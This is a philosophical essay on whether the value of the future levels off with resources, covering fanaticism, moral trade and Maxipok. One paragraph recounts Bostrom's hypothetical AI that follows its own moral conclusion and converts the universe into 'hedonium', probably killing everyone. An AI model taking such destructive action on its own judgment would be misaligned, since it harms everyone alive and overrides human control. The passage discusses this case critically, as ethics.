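Whether value levels off in practice depends on how finely one distinguishes kinds of lives. Extending Bostrom's highest estimate for the Virgo Supercluster to all the accessible stars for a billion years gives roughly 10^54 lives. Two hundred independent yes-or-no differences between lives would produce about 10^60 combinations, so no two of those lives would have to be the same. Exact duplication therefore doesn't limit the value of the future in practice. The argument that value levels off depends on the stronger claim that lives which differ in many small ways still count as nearly the same, and it isn't clear why they should.

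For total value to level off, a lack of variety must reduce the value of wellbeing itself. If variety were just one good among several, wellbeing could keep growing after variety had levelled off. The thousandth near-copy of a happy life must therefore add almost nothing, however happy the person is. This is much harder to believe than the view that variety is one good among several, because the person enjoys life just as much and may never know that the others exist.

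### Fanaticism and the St Petersburg game

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a vast good can be better than the certainty of any ordinary good. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value, getting some larger finite value with that probability is better than getting the smaller value for sure. A bounded view avoids this because, when the probability is small enough, no good is large enough to make up for it.

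Beckstead and Thomas illustrate how easily people can reason their way into fanaticism. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal, because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by a thousandth. After 50,000 exchanges the ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is about 2 in 10^22, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

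Any theory of such choices must do one of three things:

- It can be timid, which means allowing people to refuse a tiny loss of probability even when the possible gain is unlimited.
- It can be reckless, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanaticism.
- It can deny transitivity, so that each ticket is better than the one before and yet the last is not better than the first.

If people judge gambles by their expected value, timidity is equivalent to a ceiling on value. Suppose x extra years are worth x/(x + 1,000) of the ceiling. The best policy is then to accept the first six exchanges and refuse the seventh. The sixth ticket gives a 99.4% chance of a million years, and the value of a million years is so close to the ceiling that ten million years are not worth the slight extra risk.

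The eighteenth-century St Petersburg game raises a related problem. It gives a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though every prize is finite. The game is therefore better than any prize it could give, and someone who had just played would want to trade their prize, whatever it was, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem unless it rejects an even more basic principle, that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible situation.

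A ceiling on value removes the paradox. If no prize could be worth more than 1,024, the game would be worth exactly 11. A more formal argument for a ceiling is that the most natural way to extend the axioms of expected value to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes implies that value is bounded.

These are good reasons to think that value has a ceiling, but not that the ceiling is anywhere near the value achievable with the solar system's resources. A ceiling a trillion times as high as the value of the best feasible future would solve the St Petersburg paradox, and value would still be linear in resources for practical purposes. The case for a low ceiling has to come from intuitions about utopias, population and variety.

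### What caution costs

A ceiling has strange consequences of its own. Beckstead and Thomas ask us to suppose that 10^10 extra years of happy life come extremely close to the ceiling, and then offer a choice between two bets on a coin:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10^10 years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10^80 years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years in bet B can add almost no value, so the additional second of misery may be enough to make bet A better. Both bets have a 50% chance of winning, so nobody can defend choosing A as a way to avoid chasing tiny probabilities.

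They also give a step-by-step argument against a ceiling. It starts with a mechanism that has a 10% chance of activating and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A redesigned version would save 10,000 lives if activated, but with a 1% failure rate, and it would still save 999 lives when it fails. This is surely an improvement, since once activated the new version will almost certainly save ten times as many people and at worst one fewer. Each further redesign multiplies the number saved by ten and gives up one more life in the event of failure, while the failure rate stays at 1%. After 1,000 steps, the mechanism has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, but saves nobody if it fails. If 1,000 lives already had 99% of the greatest possible value, this could not be better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, so at least one of the steps would have to be a mistake. The same argument works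 with larger numbers and higher ceilings.

Bounded views can still favour betting on unlikely possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Its citizens can choose a policy that gives everyone alive a modest benefit only if the official history is true, or one that gives a few people a similar benefit only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was as good as it seems, total value is already near its upper limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. If the past was terrible, helping a few people adds much more. A bounded view can therefore favour the bet on the conspiracy.

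Beckstead and Thomas think that timidity and recklessness are both implausible for many kinds of goods. Their examples count most strongly against the view that there is a ceiling on the value of lives saved or years lived. Someone who thinks that the value of civilisations levels off, but that the value of rescuing people does not, would have to explain the difference, since a large enough rescue would save a civilisation.

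### The ancient Egyptians

The conspiracy and the hermits are instances of a wider objection, which Wilkinson traces to McMahan in 1981 and Parfit in 1984. What happened in ancient Egypt seems irrelevant to what people should do now, except where it still affects someone. On any view that breaks separability, it can be relevant even if it no longer affects anyone. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe and people in remote galaxies had wonderful lives long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might add almost nothing to the value of the world. A difference-making view avoids this by ignoring the background population, but its defenders have to explain why only humanity's contribution should count.

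The effect can be extreme when there is uncertainty about what exists elsewhere. Suppose that, with some probability, a distant galaxy contains enough happy people to bring the universe very close to the ceiling. People on Earth can choose between two projects:

- The small project creates as many people as the distant galaxy might contain, but works only in one extremely unlikely situation in which that galaxy is empty.
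- The large project creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability, but works only if the distant galaxy is full.

Beckstead and Thomas show that on any timid theory there are cases like this in which the large project is no better than the small one, even though it looks overwhelmingly better. The large project would add its people to a universe that is already almost as good as possible, while the small project would add its people to an empty one.

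Supporters of a ceiling have a partial answer, because fanatical views violate a version of separability too. Wilkinson sets out a proof by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. Gamble H gives a St Petersburg game if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and gamble T does the opposite. The two are equally good. Suppose that the same coin toss also determines how well things go in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect, and that events there follow gamble H.

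| Combined gamble | Chance of 0 | Chance of 2 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H here and H in the distant galaxy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| T here and H in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The chances of all the larger prizes are the same in both rows. So T is better than H once the distant galaxy is included, even though T and H are equally good on their own.

Wilkinson believes that a revised version of the ancient-Egypt argument still supports fanaticism. Russell's proof at least shows that linear valuers do not avoid the problem entirely. But they face it only with gambles that have no largest possible prize, and people deciding how to use a finite stock of resources may never face such a gamble. If the value of the whole universe is bounded, the problem can arise in an ordinary decision about poverty, so the objection remains more damaging to levelling-off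 views.

### Disliking the risk

People's responses to the gambles against extinction might reflect only their attitude to risk, not the value of large civilisations. Someone could believe that an ideal cosmos contains 10^22 times as much good as Common-sense utopia and still refuse to risk extinction for a chance of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define the value of a future, so their measure of value includes any dislike of risk.

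A risk-averse person prefers saving ten lives for certain to a fifty-fifty chance of saving nine or eleven. In expected utility theory, the standard account, this person assigns each outcome a utility that grows more slowly than its value, and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A utility curve with a low ceiling leads to the same choices as a value curve with a low ceiling, so it also gives the intuitive answer about extinction and the strange answers about the coin and the conspiracy.

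In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, people can give bad outcomes extra weight by adjusting the probabilities rather than the utilities. If someone squares the probability of winning, a 10% chance gets a weight of 1%. A 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size is then worth 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 of the guaranteed one, so refusing it makes sense even if value is fully linear. But a 0.1% chance of an ideal cosmos gets a weight of one in a million, which still makes it worth 10^16 guaranteed utopias. Beckstead and Thomas point out that adjusting the probabilities this way cannot prevent fanaticism unless the utilities also have a ceiling.

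Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. This would rule out the 1 in 10^22 gamble, but not a gamble with a 10% chance, which nobody thinks people should ignore. It also requires a threshold. If that were 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 could still outweigh any guaranteed good, while a chance just below the threshold would count for almost nothing.

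Some philosophers doubt that there is a real difference between valuing large outcomes less and disliking risk. John Broome, for example, thinks it is at best ambiguous to ask how much better one outcome is than another, and that gambles are one way to give the question a clear meaning. If there is a difference, it matters most when there is no risk. Suppose a civilisation could be certain of settling every accessible galaxy, but only if its first hundred billion people gave up most of their happiness. On a linear view, the sacrifice would be tiny compared with the gain, however much those people disliked risk. On a bounded view that gives Common-sense utopia most of the possible value, the gain might not be worth the sacrifice.

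## The view that dividing the resources can satisfy both

A civilisation with access to billions of galaxies could have both a small, excellent society and a vast one. A tiny share of the resources would achieve nearly everything that matters to people who think value has a low upper limit. People who think value is proportional to resources could have the rest and lose almost nothing.

### Reserving the Milky Way

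Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians settle every other accessible galaxy. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, so they keep 99.999999995% of the maximum value they could have achieved.

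The majority does just as well if, on its view, value levels off early. On one bounded view, for example, n star systems are worth n/(n + 1) of the maximum, so one system is worth half of it and the Milky Way's 500 billion systems are worth all but two parts in a trillion. If the two groups instead fought, each with an even chance of taking everything, each could expect only about half of its maximum, so dividing the resources is almost twice as good for both.

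Bostrom suggested a similar split in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined an AI that does whatever is morally right, and supposed that morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, which would probably kill everyone alive. Bostrom preferred to set the Milky Way aside for humans, animals and their descendants. By his count, that would leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, an outcome he called a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)".

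The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected to the words in brackets. The two plans differ only in what happens inside the Milky Way, so he thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the choice. The reserve might hold 10^24 thriving beings where hedonium would have supported 10^45 even happier ones. He suggests that pointing to the other galaxies may be like excusing a murder on the grounds that seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve, but denies that someone who gives great weight to this kind of morality could choose it.

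On a linear view he is right. Separability implies that an empty galaxy is just as great a loss when all the others are full, so a linear valuer who was certain of controlling everything would have no reason to give one away. But nobody has that certainty. If linear valuers have a probability p of getting everything without a deal, and a probability q of getting all but one galaxy with a deal, the deal is better for them when

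q × (1 − 5 × 10^-11) > p

An improvement of one in 20 billion in their chances is enough to justify giving up the Milky Way. The best argument for the compromise is therefore that it avoids a conflict for a very small sacrifice, not that a galaxy is too small a fraction to matter.

### Values that need only a little

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values "resource-satiable" if people can almost fully meet them with a small share of the resources. They were writing about an economy that advanced AI had made enormously richer. If world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. A very rich state might be able to give everyone on Earth an excellent life for 0.1% of its income. Raising the share it gave from nothing to 0.1% would then matter a great deal, and raising it further to 10%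 would matter much less.

Weak concern for others can be enough in such a world. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat for consumers and very slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming. As the economy grows, the cost of protecting animals becomes trivial, and even this planner eventually restricts factory farming. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never do so. The priority is therefore to keep concern for others above zero, which the paper calls "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

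The argument applies only to values that have some support, face no direct opposition, and lose out only because resources are scarce. It also requires values that level off early as resources increase. If value grew with the square root of resources, the Milky Way would provide only 0.0007% of the maximum, and reaching half the maximum would take a quarter of all accessible resources. Supporters of a bounded view with a very high ceiling would also want far more than one galaxy.

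### What very rich people would buy

The compromise is easiest if the people who control the resources want some things that level off and others that do not. Economists can describe such a person with a quasilinear utility function:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is what the person spends on goods whose benefits level off, such as personal comfort, and y is what goes to a linear aim, such as creating happy lives. The function f rises more and more slowly, while g is linear or nearly linear.

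Suppose f(x), the value of spending x dollars on comfort, is the natural logarithm of x, and g(y), the value of spending y dollars on the linear aim, is y divided by a million. An extra dollar spent on comfort then adds about 1/x, while an extra dollar spent on the linear aim always adds one millionth. The person does best to spend the first $1 million on comfort and everything after that on the linear aim. Someone who cared a thousandth as much about the aim would switch at $1 billion.

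| Wealth | Share spent on the linear aim | Share spent if concern is a thousandth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 0% | 0% |
| $2 million | 50% | 0% |
| $1 billion | 99.9% | 0% |
| $1 trillion | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

People who look entirely selfish today might therefore devote almost everything to a linear aim if they owned a galaxy. Forethought expects that once AI can do nearly all human work, the people making society's decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now.

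Under the model, most resources will go to linear aims, but those aims need not be good. Some people may want to live as long as possible, or to own galaxies the way collectors own stamps. Others may want endless temples to their god, or shrines to themselves. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds a case in which each person's desire levels off but the group's does not. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive stops wanting more once they are the richest, but if many people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all.

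Present behaviour gives little reason to expect generosity. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5%. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people spend a much larger share on others. The evidence is weak because someone can give nothing at $1 billion and nearly everything at $1 trillion, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But the figures are equally consistent with billionaires having selfish linear aims.

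The model also creates a difficulty for the compromise. In the example with stronger concern, $1 million gives a utility of about 13.8, which is 61% of what the same person would get from $10 million but only 0.0014% of what they would get from $1 trillion. A modest share therefore looks almost perfect to people while they are thinking about comfort, but almost worthless once a linear aim dominates their spending. Forethought notes that the timing of a bargain could therefore matter. People who divided the cosmos now might be content with a little, but they might demand much more after becoming very rich.

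### Trading across moral views

The Milky Way split is an example of moral trade, which is trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria cares most about the suffering of farm animals. Paul cares about global poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally, but he wouldn't find it hard to give up meat. He becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's moral views.

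Even people with opposing goals can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the two gifts roughly cancel out. Both may prefer to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like.

Through trade, linear valuers who start with a small share of the cosmos might acquire most of it. Forethought compares them to a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of the coins with a tiny part of the world's wealth because the other owners care about them less than he does. Linear valuers don't mind where their resources are or when they can use them, so they could offer nearby stars and early benefits to people who do mind, in exchange for distant galaxies.

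Ord thinks a lack of trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, and also that he would not have given up meat anyway. Written contracts and penalties can help ensure that he keeps to it, and Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts practically unbreakable. But no contract can establish what someone would have done without it. Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour, since a person might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Similarly, a group with no use for distant galaxies might claim them just to sell them to people who want them.

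### Two linear aims cannot both have nearly everything

Suppose two groups have linear aims, and each regards the other's use of resources as worthless. If one group controls a fraction a of the resources, it achieves that fraction of its maximum and the other achieves 1 − a. The two fractions add up to 1 however the groups divide the resources. An even split gives each group half of its maximum, which is no better in expectation than tossing a coin for all the resources. With a hundred such groups of equal size, each gets 1%.

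Two groups with different values can do better than an even split of resources only if some use of those resources serves both groups' aims. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If a society of these beings achieved 80% of the greatest possible value on each view, both groups would prefer it to an even split. But Forethought doubts that this will happen often, because the most efficient ways to produce bliss and to produce wisdom are probably very specific and different from each other.

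Similar moral views can make it harder to satisfy both sides by dividing the resources. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, want the same resources, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

The outcome for a linear view therefore depends on how many resources its supporters start with, compared with people with other linear aims. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in a thousand is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in a hundred of the people with roughly linear preferences. If everyone with such preferences then ended up with nearly everything between them and shared it equally, altruists would control about 1% of the cosmos. They might also disagree with one another about what is good.

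That would be poor compared with the best feasible future, but still 200 million times the share of the Milky Way civilisation. According to Forethought, arguments of this kind led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to nearly 10%. He later settled on 5% to 10%.

### Objections and threats

Some people care about what others do with their own galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who want most of the cosmos to remain a nature reserve, and people whose main concern is suffering. Both groups might regard widespread settlement as a catastrophe, whoever carried it out. Giving them a galaxy of their own would not satisfy them, because they object to what happens in the others.

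Political power can also prevent a compromise. A majority might ban something that it cares little about but that a minority considers extremely valuable. If only a few people held power, some moral views might have nobody to bargain for them.

Threats are even more dangerous. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat animals on a huge scale unless he gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, she spends the resources on things he considers worthless. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, he considers the result worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

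A few executed threats could cancel the gains from trade. If 1% of resources went to carrying them out, and each unit did 100 times as much harm as the best use does good, the outcome would be slightly worse than extinction even if people used the other 99% perfectly. Forethought concludes that if such threats can be prevented, trade probably leads to a future with most of the possible value on every kind of view it considers except the linear ones. It is unsure whether groups with different values would accept a legal system that reliably stopped threats, or whether such a system would last. Researchers have published little on the subject, partly because they worry that drawing attention to threats could make them more likely.

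### Scoring a divided cosmos

On a linear view, the value of a divided cosmos depends on who controls each part and how well they use it. Value-efficiency is the value produced per unit of resources. If group i controls a share s_i of the accessible resources, and e_i is its value-efficiency as a fraction of the best possible, the value of the whole is

V = s_1 × e_1 + s_2 × e_2 + … + s_n × e_n

Unused resources have an efficiency of 0, and harmful uses have negative efficiency. The formula again assumes that the best feasible future puts nearly all resources to nearly the best use.

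Suppose one group devotes 10% of the resources to the best possible use, others run pleasant but less efficient societies on 60%, and collectors own the remaining 30% and do nothing with it.

| Use | Share | Contribution if ordinary good uses are a tenth as efficient as the best | Contribution if they are a thousandth as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best use | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary good uses | 60% | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
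| Collected galaxies | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 0.16 | 0.1006 |

If the best use of resources is ten times as good as ordinary uses, the pleasant societies provide more than a third of the total value. If it is a thousand times as good, they provide less than 1%, and the total depends almost entirely on how much the most efficient group controls.

### Are the best uses a thousand times better?

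*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the claim that the best uses of resources are far more efficient than the rest the "Extremity of the Best". The exact version starts with all the ways people are likely to use resources if humanity survives the near future, weighted by probability, then excludes harmful and worthless uses and any use at least 90% as efficient as the one at the 99.9th percentile. The claim is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90% as efficient as the very best.

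The word "likely" is important because an outcome can be rare among the possibilities and still be likely. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors makes working cars. Similarly, almost every possible arrangement is worthless, but that does not show that people will probably choose a worthless one.

Physics limits how extreme the best uses can be. If value comes from conscious experience, and experience comes from computation, then the limit on how much computing a given quantity of resources allows also limits how much value they can produce. But that limit might be far above anything people have experienced.

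The evidence for the claim comes mostly from reports of extraordinary experiences. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his attacks might be worth ten years of life. Ten years is about 315 million seconds, so if he meant this literally, each second of bliss was worth tens of millions of seconds of ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade.

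In a preliminary survey, researchers asked people to compare the most intense experience of their lives with the next most intense. More than half said the top one was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. If intensity doubled at every step up a person's list, the best experience would be about a thousand times as intense as the eleventh best. But the question covered only the top two, and people may not be able to put reliable numbers on such comparisons.

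Research on perception gives some evidence that the best experiences might not be so far above the rest. Under a Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so a thousandfold increase in the stimulus adds only three times as much to the sensation as a tenfold increase. Perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this pattern, and there are signs that pleasant feelings do too. However, the law could hold within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

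People's choices also seem to count against the claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares ten years as good as the best moments of one's life so far with three days of the best possible experience, followed by a neutral existence for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the ten good years must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as those moments. According to the paper, the ten good years are better, or at least not clearly worse.

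Such choices may reflect human imagination more than what is possible. People did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much in so short a time, which may be why intense pain is easier to cause than intense joy. Other kinds of minds might be able to feel joy as extreme as the worst human pain.

All of this evidence concerns pleasure and pain. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the answer depends on how to compare the strength of desires between very different beings. If the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

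In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought value-efficiency was probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses of resources are far better than most others. They pointed out that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern. By January 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk* recommended agnosticism about the Extremity of the Best, after considering the same reports and survey.

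The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because the 2025 argument depends on a weaker claim than the thousandfold one. On a linear view, a near-best future is hard to reach if only a few uses of resources are even half as efficient as the best. That condition would still hold if ordinary good uses were a tenth as efficient as the best, although the thousandfold claim would then be false.

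The disagreement is clearer about what follows from uncertainty. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that even people who are unsure should expect a fat tail. If the best uses are equally likely to be 10 times or 10,000 times as good as typical ones, then on average they are about 5,000 times as good. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that the same reasoning also gives weight to hypotheses on which the ratio is 100,000, ten billion or more. Unless the probability of these hypotheses falls as fast as the ratio rises, the most extreme and least likely of them will dominate the average.

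### What division does to Maxipok

Bostrom proposed that people who want to do as much good as possible from an impartial point of view should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb Maxipok. He accepted that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls a stronger version of this assumption Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference humanity makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be close to either zero or some very high value, whatever anyone does now.

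The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The letter b marks their values if nobody acts, and x marks their values if someone takes the action. The gain in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures in which no catastrophe happens. If Dichotomy is true, those futures are all about equally good, so K hardly changes and Maxipok is good advice.

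The argument from the Extremity of the Best to Dichotomy assumes that a whole civilisation makes a single choice about how to use its resources. If the best use is a thousand times better than ordinary ones, a civilisation that chooses it achieves nearly everything, and any other achieves almost nothing. But if different groups control different galaxies, the value of the future can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how much the most efficient group controls.

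Changing those shares can then matter as much as preventing catastrophe. In MacAskill's earlier illustration, where humanity had an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, removing all the risk added 0.02 to the future's expected value. On a linear view, moving 2.5% of the accessible resources from worthless uses to the best one would add the same amount (0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02).

Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations might approach the best possible path over time if they started out good enough. In that case, the initial shares would matter less. The quasilinear model gives this some support, since even a slight preference for doing good might eventually determine how very rich people spend their wealth. But they could just as easily have linear aims that aren't good. A dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

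For a change in shares to have a large effect, the shares also have to last. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they could, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. The distances are enormous, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. The groups that settled space first might then keep their territory indefinitely. According to the paper, values, institutions or shares of resources are at least as likely to become effectively permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

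On a bounded view with a low ceiling, dividing the resources does less damage to Dichotomy. A small share used well can bring the future close to the ceiling, as long as other groups do not use their shares to produce something bad.

Maxipok can even recommend an action that makes the future worse. In an example called Strong World Government, small terrorist groups can build biological weapons that would kill everyone. A powerful world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0, but it would also permanently reduce moral and cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. If the future would be worth K when humanity survives without the government, the government lowers the expected value from 0.99 × K to 0.95 × K. Maxipok still favours the government, because the principle is based only on extinction risk.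 With a 5% loss of value, the government would be worth having only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

The example specifies a loss of value, not of resources. Suppose instead that the government's only drawback was that it left 5% of the accessible galaxies permanently empty. On a linear view, a future that would otherwise have used every galaxy well would still lose 5% of its value, and the government would still be a mistake. On a bounded view where one galaxy can provide almost all the possible value, 19 billion galaxies are practically as good as 20 billion, so people who hold that view should accept the government for the sake of the 1%.

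## How much levelling off is needed to change the verdict

The linear view and a bounded view with a low ceiling are extremes, and there are many views in between on which value levels off more or less quickly. On some of these, Common-sense utopia and the Milky Way civilisation are both still near zero, while on others both futures achieve most of the possible value.

### Three kinds of curve

Let R be the number of star systems that a civilisation puts to the best possible use. R is 1 for Common-sense utopia, 5 × 10^11 for the Milky Way civilisation and 10^22 for a civilisation that uses all the accessible resources. If V(R) is the value of using R star systems, then a future's value on the scale from 0 to 1 is

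V(R) / V(10^22)

Three simple kinds of function show what levelling off can do:

- A power function, R^a, where a is between 0 and 1. The square root is the case where a is 0.5. Value levels off faster when a is smaller, but it never reaches a ceiling.
- The logarithm, ln(1 + R). Once R is large, each doubling adds about the same amount of value. There is no ceiling here either.
- A bounded function, R/(R + k). Value can never exceed 1, and it reaches half of that when R equals k, so k is the half-way point.

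The values in the table are illustrations, not estimates of what any future is worth. They are based on the assumption that nobody else lives in the universe and that neither future contains suffering or other bads.

| Value function | Common-sense utopia | Milky Way civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| R^0.9 | 2 × 10^-20 | 5 × 10^-10 |
| R^0.5 (square root) | 10^-11 | 7 × 10^-6 |
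| R^0.1 | 0.006 | 0.09 |
| R^0.03 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| R^0.014 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| ln(1 + R) | 0.014 | 0.53 |
| R/(R + k), k = 1 | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| R/(R + k), k = 10^15 | 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| R/(R + k), k = 10^22 | 2 × 10^-22 | 10^-10 |

The square root already levels off considerably, but the Milky Way civilisation is still worth only about 7 × 10^-6 times as much as one that used everything. Someone with this view would therefore prefer a 1 in 100,000 chance of a civilisation that used everything, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of a whole galaxy used perfectly.

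This is because going from one star system to all 10^22 takes about 73 doublings of resources, 39 to fill the Milky Way and 34 to fill everything else. On the square-root view, each doubling raises value by 41%, so the last 34 multiply it by about 140,000. For the Milky Way civilisation to be worth 0.5, those 34 doublings can only double the value in total. Each can then add only about 2%, which requires a to be about 0.03. For Common-sense utopia to be worth 0.5, all 73 doublings together can only double the value, which requires a to be about 0.014.

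A lower standard does not help much. The Milky Way civilisation is worth at least 0.01 only if *a* is no more than about 0.19, and Common-sense utopia only if *a* is no more than about 0.09.

Power functions that level off this fast are also hard to believe because they level off just as fast at small scales. If population is proportional to resources and a is 0.03, a single happy village of a hundred people has more than half the value of Common-sense utopia, which has a hundred billion. If a is 0.014, the village has about three-quarters of the utopia's value. People who think a second galaxy adds little value don't usually think the same of a second village.

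### Levelling off without a ceiling

Under the logarithm, each doubling of resources adds about the same value. The Milky Way civilisation has completed 39 of the 73 doublings, so its value is a little over 0.5. Common-sense utopia has the equivalent of one doubling, so its value is about 0.014.

Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value levels off without a ceiling, because they think these views are less plausible than bounded ones and that fewer futures would come close to the best if they were true. MacAskill explains that these views give up separability, as bounded views do, but still favour tiny chances of enormous value, as linear views do. That is a reasonable case against their plausibility, but a view without a ceiling can assign small futures much more value than a bounded view does. The logarithm makes the Milky Way civilisation worth 0.53, while a bounded view with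 a half-way point of 10^22 star systems makes it worth 10^-10.

The logarithm's results also depend on the unit used for R, which sets how large a civilisation must be before its value starts to level off. The curve ln(1 + R) is nearly straight while R is well below 1 and bends after that, so counting in star systems makes it bend at about one star system. If R counted galaxies instead, the Milky Way civilisation would be worth 0.03 and Common-sense utopia about 8 × 10^-14.

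### The half-way point

The bounded function makes that choice explicit. When k is much larger than R but much smaller than 10^22, a future's value is roughly R/k. If the half-way point is 10^15 star systems, or 2,000 galaxies, the Milky Way civilisation is worth about 1/2,000. If it is 10^22, the curve is still almost straight at thousands of galaxies, and both futures are worth only twice what they are worth on a linear view.

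The exact formula matters less than the half-way point. The bounded function 1 − 2^(−R/k) also reaches half its ceiling at k, then covers half of the remaining distance with each further k star systems. With k at 10^15, it makes the Milky Way civilisation worth 3.5 × 10^-4 instead of 5 × 10^-4. By contrast, moving the half-way point from one star system to 10^22 changes the answer by a factor of ten billion.

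If the half-way point is low, a large civilisation also loses little value by using its resources inefficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on a bounded view, scale can make up for inefficiency. Suppose the Milky Way civilisation uses its resources only a thousandth as well as possible, which reduces R to 5 × 10^8. On a linear view, it loses 99.9% of its value. On the logarithmic view, its value falls from 0.53 to 0.40. On a bounded view with a half-way point of one star system, it loses almost nothing.

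Common-sense utopia has no such margin. The table treats it as using a whole star system perfectly, but a hundred billion people might use far less. If they used only as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, R would be 5 × 10^-10, and the society's value would be near zero even with a half-way point of one star system. Anyone who thinks this society has half of all possible value would have to set the half-way point at whatever the society uses.

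### A narrow window for the ceiling

A ceiling can also be too low. MacAskill and Guive Assadi explain in *Beyond Existential Risk* that a ceiling has to fall within a fairly small range to make most surviving futures about equally good without defeating the usual case for longtermism. It must be low enough for most of those futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world is not close to it already. If the world were already close, there would be no huge gain from avoiding existential catastrophe.

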